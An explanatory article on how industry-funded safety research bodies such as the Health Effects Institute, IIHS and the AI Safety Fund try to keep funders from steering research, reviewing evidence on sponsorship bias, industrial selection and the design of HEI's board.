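# How industry-funded safety research bodies protect their independence

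## What these bodies are and what independence means

An industry-funded safety research body studies the hazards of an industry's products with money from that industry, or from another industry that has a stake in the results. Some run their own laboratories, and others give grants to university scientists and publish the findings. In the United States, one body studies the health effects of vehicle exhaust, and another crashes cars to see how well they protect the people inside. Since 2023, several AI companies have also paid into a fund for research on the risks of advanced AI.

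The funders, which some bodies call "sponsors", may be companies, industry groups, government agencies or foundations. A company with a product to sell will usually prefer some findings to others, so these bodies adopt safeguards, which are rules or structures meant to keep funders from steering the research.

### Why an industry pays to study its own hazards

The simplest reason for industry to fund safety research is that it has the money. Daniel Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies vehicle exhaust and other air pollution, told a workshop in December 2022 that public funding for environmental health research had fallen. That raises the question of who will pay instead. His remarks appear in *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), part of a record of the workshop by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Another argument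 is fairness. David Michaels, a public health professor at George Washington University, argued at the same workshop that polluters and makers of hazardous chemicals should pay for the research but have no control over it.

Companies also hold knowledge that outsiders lack. An engine maker knows how its engines burn fuel, and an AI developer can examine a model before anyone else sees it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a crash-research body funded by car insurers, works partly from its members' claims records. According to IIHS's *Membership* page, the insurers that supply those records account for about 85% of US premiums for private car liability insurance. No university could assemble that data without the companies' help.

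A company that keeps the money and expertise in-house and studies its own products persuades few people, even if the work is sound, because outsiders have learned to distrust such results. The National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) sets out Michaels's long list of reasons for this distrust. One concerns PFOA and PFOS, two industrial chemicals that have contaminated drinking water. In 2002 West Virginia followed the recommendation of a consulting firm hired by the chemical company DuPont and set the safe level in drinking water at 150 parts per billion, 150 times DuPont's own internal limit. Between 2005 and 2013 independent scientists found probable links between PFOA and several diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer. By 2022 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had lowered its advisory level for PFOA to 0.004 parts per trillion.

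Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. Relations between the EPA and the industry were poor, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance anyone's understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the chief executives of the vehicle companies agreed that there had to be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980. The EPA wanted evidence that would hold up if the industry challenged it, while the companies wanted evidence the EPA would accept.

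### Three freedoms

People often talk about independence as though a research body either has it or does not. It is more useful to ask what exactly the researchers are free to do. The Ministerial Conference on the European Research Area's *Bonn Declaration on Freedom of Scientific Research* (2020), which EU research ministers adopted, offers a starting point. Its definition of scientific freedom includes the right to define research questions, to gather material and use sound methods, and to publish the results openly. The ministers were worried about censorship by governments and institutions more than about corporate money, but the list carries over well. For a body that depends on funders, it comes down to three freedoms:

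- the freedom to choose the questions
- the freedom to carry out the study
- the freedom to publish the result and say what it means

Suppose a body is considering a study of whether diesel exhaust damages children's lungs. A funder who can influence the choice of questions might get it to study something else. If the study goes ahead, a funder with a say in the methods might suggest measuring exposure on quieter streets. A funder with influence over publication could delay the report or press for a summary that calls a clear effect "inconclusive". Funders can also have influence after publication. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) lists communication, access to data, reanalysis and replication among the places where a funding source can introduce bias.

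A body can have some of these freedoms and lack others. HEI's funders, for example, have no part in selecting research teams, overseeing the work or reviewing results before publication, so on paper its researchers are free to carry out and publish their studies. But the funders, along with scientists and environmental groups, give input on which topics matter most, which gives them some influence over the research questions. At the 2022 workshop, Lisa Bero, an editor at Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, set a stricter standard. Bero said independent investigators and funders should control the research through the whole cycle, of which publication is only the last step.

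The freedom to choose the questions is the hardest of the three to check from outside. A funder that interferes with a study's conduct or publication usually leaves evidence. Reviewers can compare a published trial with its original protocol, and *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites evidence of discrepancies between the two in trials that drug companies sponsored. Trial registers also let anyone see when results are missing. The US National Institutes of Health requires the researchers it funds to register a clinical trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant, and to report a summary of results within a year of the trial's primary completion date.

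A body's research agenda, meaning the questions it studies and those it leaves out, limits what it can discover. A body could publish every result in full and still never study the worst hazard. No register lists the studies that nobody commissioned, and those studies have no protocol, no data and no investigator who can complain. Staff may have left out proposals they guessed would be unwelcome, even if the funder forbade nothing.

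Asking researchers does not settle whether industry skews academic agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that earlier work on this question relied on surveys, interviews and case studies, and came to opposite conclusions. Scientists who answer a survey may not notice the outside influences on their own choice of topics. The same caution applies to *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, which reviews what alcohol researchers think about industry funding. One view in it is that the industry funds only certain kinds of issue and leaves many key questions alone. That may well be right, but it is an opinion, and nobody in the review measured whether it is true.

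Counting projects by topic gives better evidence. Fabbri and colleagues did this for a set of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and about 10% with highly processed food. This is what one would expect if food companies preferred research that directs attention away from food. However, the figures don't show what the same scientists would have studied with other funding, or identify any particular study that wasn't done.

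The best evidence of industry influence comes from inside the companies, and outsiders seldom get it. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, an analysis of industry-funded research on secondhand smoke, explains that researchers could examine how the influence worked only because millions of pages of internal tobacco documents had become public.

### Three bodies and who pays for them

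The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a nonprofit corporation that funds research on the health effects of air pollution. According to its *About HEI* page, it has funded more than 390 projects, on pollutants including ozone, diesel exhaust and fine particles. Its core funding comes from the EPA and from vehicle and engine makers, 19 of which are listed as sponsors in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The vehicle makers are therefore paying for research on their own products. HEI says the two sides' contributions are typically balanced, but they vary. In the year to June 2025, industry contributed $5.25 million, while the EPA's grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million the year before to $2.2 million. The EPA paid a further $5.1 million under contracts for a separate energy research programme.

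IIHS tests and rates vehicles and studies drivers and roads. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959 to support other people's safety work, and about a decade later it became a research organisation in its own right, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. More than 100 insurance companies now belong to it, and its *Member groups* page states that insurers and insurance associations support it entirely. The insurers pay for the research but are not its subject. A poor crash-test result embarrasses the carmaker, and insurers have reason to want safer cars because they pay for the damage and injuries.

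The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is a grant fund with no laboratory. It supports research on the safety and security of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, including ways for third parties to evaluate them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 with philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives its size as just over $10 million in total, less than HEI takes in in a single year. The four developers build the kind of systems that the grantees study, so they are in the same position as HEI's vehicle makers.

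### How the money is arranged

These bodies differ in how the money reaches the researchers. In joint funding, the core money comes from two or more parties with opposed interests in the results, such as a regulator and the companies it regulates. HEI is the standard example. The hope is that no funder will let another bias the work.

In pooled funding, several companies pay into one fund, so that no grant comes from a single company. Both IIHS and the AISF work this way. Pooling reduces any one company's influence over a researcher, but it does little to protect a finding that all the contributors would dislike. The AISF also has philanthropic donors, which may help because they have no AI product to defend. This does not make it a case of joint funding, though, because those donors are not the developers' regulators or opponents.

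A levy, unlike a donation, is a payment that the law requires from companies, so a company that dislikes a result cannot stop paying. None of the three bodies is funded by a levy. IIHS dues somewhat resemble one, because each insurer pays a share of the budget in proportion to the premiums it writes, but no insurer has to join. IIHS offers new members a reduced rate, which starts at 20% of the full assessment and rises to 100% by the fifth year.

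An outside administrator is an organisation, separate from the funders, that runs calls for proposals and awards grants. When the AISF made its first grants, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the Meridian Institute as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own association, has managed the fund since then.

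### Conflicts of interest, independence and credibility

A conflict of interest is a tie, such as a job, shares or a grant, that gives someone a stake in a decision they ought to make impartially. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it more exactly as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgements about a primary one. The primary interest might be sound research, and the secondary interest might be income or career advancement.

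Under this definition, a conflict of interest exists whether or not it affects anyone's decisions. A scientist who owns shares in a carmaker and sits on a committee that chooses exhaust studies has a conflict from the first meeting, even if the shares never affect how the scientist votes. The National Academies say that outsiders can rarely work out someone's motives, and that people competent to judge a decision may not be able to do so until the damage is done. This is their answer to people with conflicts, who often object that they should be judged by their actual decisions. The influence can also be unconscious, and research suggests that even small gifts can have an effect. Institutions can have conflicts too, and any body that takes carmakers' money to study car exhaust has one from the start.

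Rules about conflicts of interest are meant to protect judgement itself and to give the public good reason to trust it. Auditors have long distinguished between these two purposes. Under a US auditing standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of public companies, auditors are independent if they are intellectually honest, but to be *recognised* as independent they must also be "free from any obligation to or interest in the client". An auditor who is also a director of the client might be honest, but the public would still be unlikely to accept the audit.

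The same holds for research bodies, which are independent in fact if their funders do not steer the work, and credible if other people believe that they do not. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report on HEI that the US Congress requested from its audit office, covered HEI's organisational structure and internal controls, as well as the credibility of its research and whether it had reduced disputes. A body's scientists might be beyond reproach and still have no one's trust because of who pays them, or a body might have a distinguished board and a fine reputation while its funders quietly choose the questions.

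Some rules mainly serve credibility. HEI takes no policy positions because its board worries that people would read later results as support for a position HEI had already taken. Disclosing funding is also supposed to increase trust, but it may have little effect on the general public. Bero mentioned preliminary survey data in which people could not say how conflict-of-interest statements affected their trust, because they did not understand the statements.

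Well-informed people can disagree about the same arrangement. Michaels held up HEI as a good example because the balance between EPA and industry money can offset the biases of each. Gary Ruskin, head of the investigative group U.S. Right to Know, called a partnership of that kind a "nonstarter" for the food and chemical industries. His reason was that internal documents show Coca-Cola and makers of ultraprocessed food promoting public-private partnerships as a way to manage the public health debate. Those documents are a serious reason to doubt the companies' motives, but they are not evidence that anyone has steered HEI's research. Michaels's praise is based on how HEI is funded, and it doesn't show which studies HEI might have commissioned with different funders.

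## How funders shape research without falsifying results

Funders can influence research at every stage, from the choice of question to the wording of the conclusions, even when every scientist involved reports the data honestly. Most of this influence breaks no rule, so it is harder to spot than fraud, and a research body can't protect itself just by hiring honest people.

### Choosing the question

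Most health problems have more than one cause, so a company can pay for research on the causes it isn't responsible for. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on physical activity. The science may be good, since inactivity does harm health, but the work also helped distract from the role of sugary drinks, according to *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for people who review health evidence. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call this "industrial distraction". Another of their examples is the tobacco industry's promotion of research on asbestos, which worked as a distraction from cigarettes because asbestos does cause lung cancer.

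In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review that mapped existing research on how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. They found 36 articles from many fields. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, 19 of these compared research topics across funding sources and showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies can market. Of the rest, seven analysed internal industry documents and ten used surveys or interviews with researchers.

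The internal documents describe the strategies companies used to reshape whole fields around topics that supported their legal and policy positions. However, in one set of nutrition cohort studies, topics did not differ significantly between industry-funded studies and the others. Few of those studies disclosed any food-industry funding, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

### Designing the study

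Researchers have to decide what to measure, for how long and against what comparison, and these decisions can settle much of the result in advance. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A trial like this can show accurately that a drug works without showing whether a competitor's drug works better.

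The choice of statistical rules can also affect what a study reports. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect, and researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used a looser threshold of 0.1 in published research on its platform's benefits for well-being. When Meta and academic researchers studied possible harms to the 2020 US election, they used stricter rules. They found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant. This correction is good practice, but even the corrected result would have counted as significant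 at the threshold Meta had used for well-being.

During the same election project, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period, and did not disclose them when the research came out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone is measuring the pollution. The journals' reviewers could not account for the measures because they did not know about them.

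### Choosing the researchers

A funder that leaves study design entirely to scientists can still pick scientists whose designs suit it. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats.

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard had proposed that suppressing these heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he also warned that the drugs could threaten patients' survival, so the Harvard group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead counted irregular heartbeats, a surrogate endpoint, which is a convenient measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. This method produced results in days or weeks, while a study of survival would take years and cost far more.

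Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. After Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the views he had held before taking industry money. He chaired a conference that manufacturers convened on how the US drug regulator should evaluate the drugs, and became a leading figure in the field. During the 1980s the surrogate endpoint became the default, even among researchers without industry funding.

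In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in that trial, which is evidence against the idea that the companies had corrupted them.

### Keeping results unpublished

A company that studies its own products can decide not to publish what it finds. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children from its apps and virtual reality devices. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the four said that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using the devices. Meta responded that any deletions would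 have been to protect minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give this advice, it may have mattered more than the deletions, because nobody can leak or subpoena data that were never gathered.

Companies can also publish their successes and leave out their failures. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform intervened in 2020. Hate speech rose and then fell on all platforms in that period, so the fall might have happened anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that failed. They suspect that some did fail, but outsiders can't find out without the company's records.

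### Interpreting the results

Authors who review the same body of evidence can still reach opposite conclusions. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) identified 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 and examined whether their conclusions were associated with their quality, their authors' affiliations or other characteristics. The main result, according to the BMJ's news report *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, was that reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful.

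This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, so it exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the reviews by unaffiliated authors had found passive smoking harmless, an odds ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the industry-linked reviews did. That would still be an enormous difference, but about ninefold rather than 88-fold.

Very few of the reviews were systematic, so most authors had not committed to a method for finding and weighing studies. This left them plenty of freedom to choose which studies to include and how much weight to give them. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not take the funding into account.

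### How often results favour the funder

The best measurements come from medicine, because clinical trials resemble one another and most trial reports name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

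The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
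| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The harms result matters most for safety research, but its confidence interval is so wide that sponsorship might make favourable results more common, make them less common or make no difference.

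The sponsored studies were similar to the others in how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up and reported outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. The standard checks for bias therefore do not detect whatever produces the favourable results. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the reviewers' possible explanations included the framing of questions, the choice of analysis and "spin" in the conclusions. The last row of the table is consistent with spin, because conclusions matched results less often in the sponsored studies.

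More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders.

In nutrition the gap is wider. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* looked at ten leading journals in 2018 and classed 55.6% of articles with food-industry involvement as favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7% of a random sample of articles without it. The proportion of unfavourable articles was about the same in both groups, so the articles with industry involvement had more favourable findings and fewer neutral ones. The split is sharper in research on sugary drinks, weight gain and diabetes, where most industry-sponsored studies found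 no effect and nearly all the independent ones found a link, according to *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research*.

Most of these numbers describe companies that pay for studies of their own products. Bodies such as HEI put other people and procedures between the funder and the scientist. The numbers are a good reason to want those procedures, but they don't measure how much bias remains with them in place.

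### Industry ties in AI and social media research

Computing research has no equivalent of the Cochrane review. Recent studies of the field mostly measure how common industry ties are, without testing whether the results favour the companies.

Counts of industry ties depend heavily on what is treated as a tie. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models, had at least one author who worked for a company. For 2024, the figure was more than one in three. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted only papers that acknowledged industry funding. In about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences, the share rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their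 data. Acknowledgements miss some funding, so these percentages are a minimum. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of the industry-funded papers reached a high citation rate, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, checked what authors had disclosed in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records to find which of the 1,210 authors had received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted a tie only if it fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

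By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie to industry, but readers could have learned of one from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. A paper counted if even one author had a tie, and only 21% of authors did. Long relationships were rarer still. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years of support each author had received from each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total.

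Editors and reviewers had industry ties as well. Of the 80 academic editors the researchers identified, 34% had a tie at some point, as did about 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. The researchers estimate that only about one paper in five had no industry tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. That estimate is less certain than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the named ones, and reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical.

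They also found that industry ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern would suit a company that wanted the public to blame users rather than product design. In the other three topic areas, including mental health, ties were about as common as in the full set of papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the research agendas of five AI companies and six US universities by classifying 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies focused increasingly on work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended. Only 4% of their papers dealt with a group of risks that arise in use, including persuasion, misinformation and medical or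 financial advice. Strauss and colleagues attribute this gap to commercial incentives, but the figure for the universities was only 6%, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. Academics have little access to data on how people use AI products, which would hold back this kind of research whoever paid for it.

### What the correlations cannot show

Industry-funded studies can produce more favourable results than other studies even if the funders don't influence them. For example, a drug company might wait until early evidence looks good before it pays for a large trial, so its trials would succeed more often than other people's. Cochrane says that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the money changed the results.

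Weaker methods don't seem to explain the link between industry funding and results. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* notes that the link remains after researchers control for other biases in the methods. A company's skill at picking winners also would not explain why authors with tobacco money read the literature on passive smoking so differently from everyone else.

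A correlation between funding and favourable results does not show how the two are connected, even if the link is causal. The funder may have changed what scientists do, or it may have chosen scientists who were already doing work it liked. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also cannot tell from the data whether industry ties help scientists become prominent or companies seek out scientists who are already prominent.

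A correlation between sponsorship and favourable results across thousands of studies is weak evidence that any one of them is biased. Many sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug because the drug worked.

### Industrial selection

Holman and Bruner argue that industry funding can bias a whole field even if money never affects any scientist's judgement. This requires that scientists start out with different methods, that productive scientists gain influence, and that companies can choose whom they fund. Holman and Bruner call the result "industrial selection", and they tested the idea in a computer simulation adapted from one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

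The simulation has 20 scientists and two options, which in the heart-drug case are giving the drug and withholding it. Withholding it is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45% for the drug, but the scientists don't know this. In each round:

1. Every scientist runs trials of whichever option currently seems better. Without industry money, a scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.
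2. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
3. There is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. A newcomer takes the empty place and copies the method of an existing scientist. A scientist who runs 10% of the trials has a 10% chance of being the one the newcomer copies.

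Scientists use different methods to decide what counts as a success. The simulation represents this by giving each scientist a personal success rate for the drug, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true rate of 45%. A wider curve represents more varied methods. A scientist whose personal rate is 55% is honestly using a measure that makes the drug look more effective than it is.

The company then funds every scientist whose method gives the drug a success rate that exceeds the true rate by more than some threshold. With a threshold of three percentage points, this means any rate above 48%. The funding pays for 20 or 100 extra trials a round, depending on the run. It never alters a scientist's method, and the scientists ignore it when they form their beliefs. But funded scientists contribute more of the evidence that everyone else relies on, and they train more of the newcomers.

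In Holman and Bruner's simulations, even a small amount of company money made scientists significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more money made this less likely still. Some runs went wrong without company money, because very varied methods can mislead a field by themselves. When all the scientists used the same method, the money had no such effect, because the company had no one to single out for funding.

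In the simulation, even grants from a neutral public agency made the bias worse when they went to the most productive scientists, many of whom were productive only because of the company. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials in judging productivity, the field became considerably more reliable. A real agency could do this only if it knew which work industry had paid for.

The company in the simulation knows in advance which way each scientist's method leans, and one could object that no real company knows that. In later simulations, a company that had to learn this from the scientists' results still pulled the field away from the truth, though a second funder that awarded grants at random offset some of the effect. Schöppl built a different kind of model, in which industry either steers scientists towards uninformative experiments or releases only misleading findings from its private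 research. Industry influence remained a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions. These simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not how much of the bias in drug trials or nutrition research comes from it.

### A made-up example of selection

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how selection works. Suppose 250 laboratories study a product that causes harm. Half use a weak method that detects the harm 20% of the time, and half use a strong method that detects it 60% of the time. Each laboratory runs one study per round and reports the result honestly. The funder then renews only the laboratories that reported no harm.

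In the first round, 80% of the weak-method laboratories find nothing and keep their funding, but only 40% of the strong-method laboratories do. A laboratory using the weak method is therefore twice as likely to keep its funding in each round.

| | Weak-method laboratories | Strong-method laboratories | Weak method's share | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 125 | 125 | 50% | 40% |
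| After round 1 | 100 | 50 | 67% | 33% |
| After round 2 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 28% |
| After round 3 | 64 | 8 | 89% | 24% |

After three rounds, the average chance of detecting the harm has fallen from 40% to about 24%. The product is as dangerous as before, but someone who followed only the published results would see reports of harm becoming rarer and might well feel reassured. The funder can cause this simply by preferring favorable results, without understanding the methods or even knowing that there are two.

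A real funder would probably drop fewer of the laboratories that reported harm. If it dropped half of them each round, the weak method's share would reach 68% after three rounds, and the average detection rate would fall to about 33%. If it renewed laboratories without regard to their results, each method's share would stay at 50%.

### What disclosure, peer review and data sharing can do

Disclosure helps most with interpretation and with the choice of researchers. A reader who knows that a tobacco company paid for a review can treat its conclusion with more caution, although readers may not do so. A public agency that knows who funded what can avoid rewarding scientists for work that industry paid for. But disclosure depends on authors, and the social media papers show how often they fail to disclose funding. Disclosure also doesn't remove any bias in the study itself, such as bias from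 a badly chosen comparison drug.

Peer reviewers can catch a poor design or an exaggerated conclusion if the evidence is in the manuscript. They could not have caught Meta's 63 undisclosed measures, and they never see studies that a company decides not to submit. Some reviewers also have their own ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with industry ties handled about a third of the papers that had academic editors, and that 11% of the papers those editors handled were by their own recent co-authors.

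Data sharing lets other scientists rerun an analysis with a different threshold or check a conclusion against the results. It is still rare where it would be most useful, with data available from five of the 409 industry-sponsored trials among the most cited. It also works only if the data are complete. Meta supplied data to academics through a programme called Social Science One, and several papers came out before anyone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that this was deliberate, but the academics had no other source to check the data against. Registering studies in advance makes it harder to bury a bad result, but a company with its own data can look at the result before deciding whether to register the study.

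Disclosure, peer review and data sharing don't prevent industrial selection. In the made-up example, every laboratory could do all three and the weak method would still take over. Holman and Bruner make the same point about published guidance on accepting industry money, which recommends freedom to publish, protection for whistleblowers and oversight by an independent third party. Scientists could follow this guidance perfectly and the field could still become biased, because the bias comes from the funder's choices rather than from anything the scientists do.

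Disclosure, peer review and data sharing do even less to protect the choice of question, because they apply only to studies that someone has already decided to do. At best, full disclosure would let outsiders count topics by funder and notice years later that a subject had received little attention. For that subject to be studied, someone other than the funder has to be able to choose the question and pay for the research.

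## Balancing opposed funders: the Health Effects Institute's money and board

The founders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) took money from two interested parties that distrusted each other, the EPA and the vehicle makers, and put a board that both had approved between the funders and the scientists. The arrangement has lasted since 1980. It depends on the two funders wanting different things and on both continuing to pay, and since 2025 both conditions have been in some doubt.

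### How HEI began

The early studies of carbon monoxide were particularly controversial in the dispute that led to the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The amendments required manufacturers to test their emissions and required the head of the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that endangered public health.

In *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), Terry Keating, an EPA official, explains that the duty was a heavy burden on the industry but did little for the EPA, which had no more reason than before to trust the industry's research.

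Charles Powers, the chief environmental officer of the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, proposed an independent institute that the EPA and the vehicle industry would both pay for. They persuaded senior leaders, including the heads of the big car companies, to support it. Each side agreed to contribute about $3 million a year.

This history comes mainly from people with ties to HEI. Powers co-wrote the workshop report, and EPA's grant record *Health Effects Institute (2020-2025)* lists Keating as the project officer for a later grant. They are probably right about who proposed what, but they had little reason to dwell on anyone's objections.

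### What balance is supposed to do

Neither the EPA nor the carmakers supervise HEI's studies, but both funders see who is joining the board, comment on the research plan, and can read the full reports and ask for the data. Each therefore has a chance to catch HEI favouring the other.

Both sides also lose if nobody believes the results. In an invented example, an honest study has a 50% chance of finding that a new engine is harmless, and this finding is worth $100 million to the engine's maker if the EPA accepts it. If the EPA always accepts honest findings, an honest study is worth $50 million to the company on average. A rigged study finds the engine harmless 90% of the time, but if the EPA accepts such findings only half the time, the rigged study is worth $45 million on average, less than the honest one. The rigged study is worth more only if the chance of acceptance is above about 56%.

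Joint funding is meant to make a regulator harder to fool, because the regulator follows the research from the start instead of receiving a finished report from a company. Joint funding should also make it harder for the EPA to exaggerate a hazard, because the agency's evidence would have to survive the industry's challenge.

The calculation assumes that the company wants to settle the question. A company that would be content with ten more years of doubt only needs enough people to stop believing the other studies, even if no one believes its own.

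Guston and colleagues call HEI a possible "boundary organization", meaning a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. In their theory, such a body doesn't need to isolate itself from opposing authorities, because being accountable to them keeps it stable. They compare HEI to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions under a governing board drawn from both parties. The office stayed neutral because it had to satisfy both parties. Its neutrality did not stop a new Republican majority from closing it in 1995, mainly to save money.

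Balance also doesn't ensure that HEI studies questions both funders would rather avoid. If the EPA required a new exhaust filter and carmakers fitted it to every vehicle, a finding that the filter released something harmful would embarrass both of them, so neither would have much reason to ask for the study. Environmental groups can suggest topics to HEI, but they don't provide its core funding or approve its board.

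HEI publishes results that its funders might not welcome. In 2025 it published a study led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University, which found that national tailpipe rules had probably helped reduce adverse birth outcomes, but that local measures against traffic congestion had made little difference to births. The first finding is awkward for companies that would like looser rules, and the second for officials who favour congestion measures. Such results are some evidence that neither side controls publication.

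### The board and the power to approve it

The board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) appoints the committees that choose and review studies, and gives final approval to the studies they choose. Anyone who controlled the board could therefore influence the rest of the process. HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes board members as senior leaders "approved by but not affiliated with sponsors". The head of the EPA and the core industry funders must both approve them. After that, Keating writes, the board acts as an independent body. The funders have no vote on whom it appoints to the committees.

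The first board gave HEI credibility before it had published anything. Its chair, Archibald Cox, had been the Watergate special prosecutor and was fired after refusing to drop his demand for President Nixon's tapes. The presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs were also members. Cox chaired the board until 2001. The current chair, Richard Meserve, used to head the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and about half of the other current members are professors or deans.

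The rule against affiliation removes the most obvious source of pressure, because no board member depends on the EPA or a carmaker for a salary, but it still allows some connections. Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, told a congressional committee that the board had no current employees of the funders, which leaves room for former ones. He also argued against excluding good scientists merely because industry or the EPA had once paid for their work. This is reasonable, since air pollution research is a small field and excluding them would leave few experts, but someone then has to judge which past ties matter.

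Approval is a weaker power than appointment, but it still lets funders affect who sits on the board. Suppose there are 100 plausible candidates. The carmakers would reject 20 of them as too hostile to industry, and the EPA would reject 20 others as too friendly to it. If both can object, the board comes from the remaining 60, but if only the carmakers can, it comes from a pool of 80 that leans their way, even though everyone in it is honest. Holman and Bruner described the same kind of selection among scientists.

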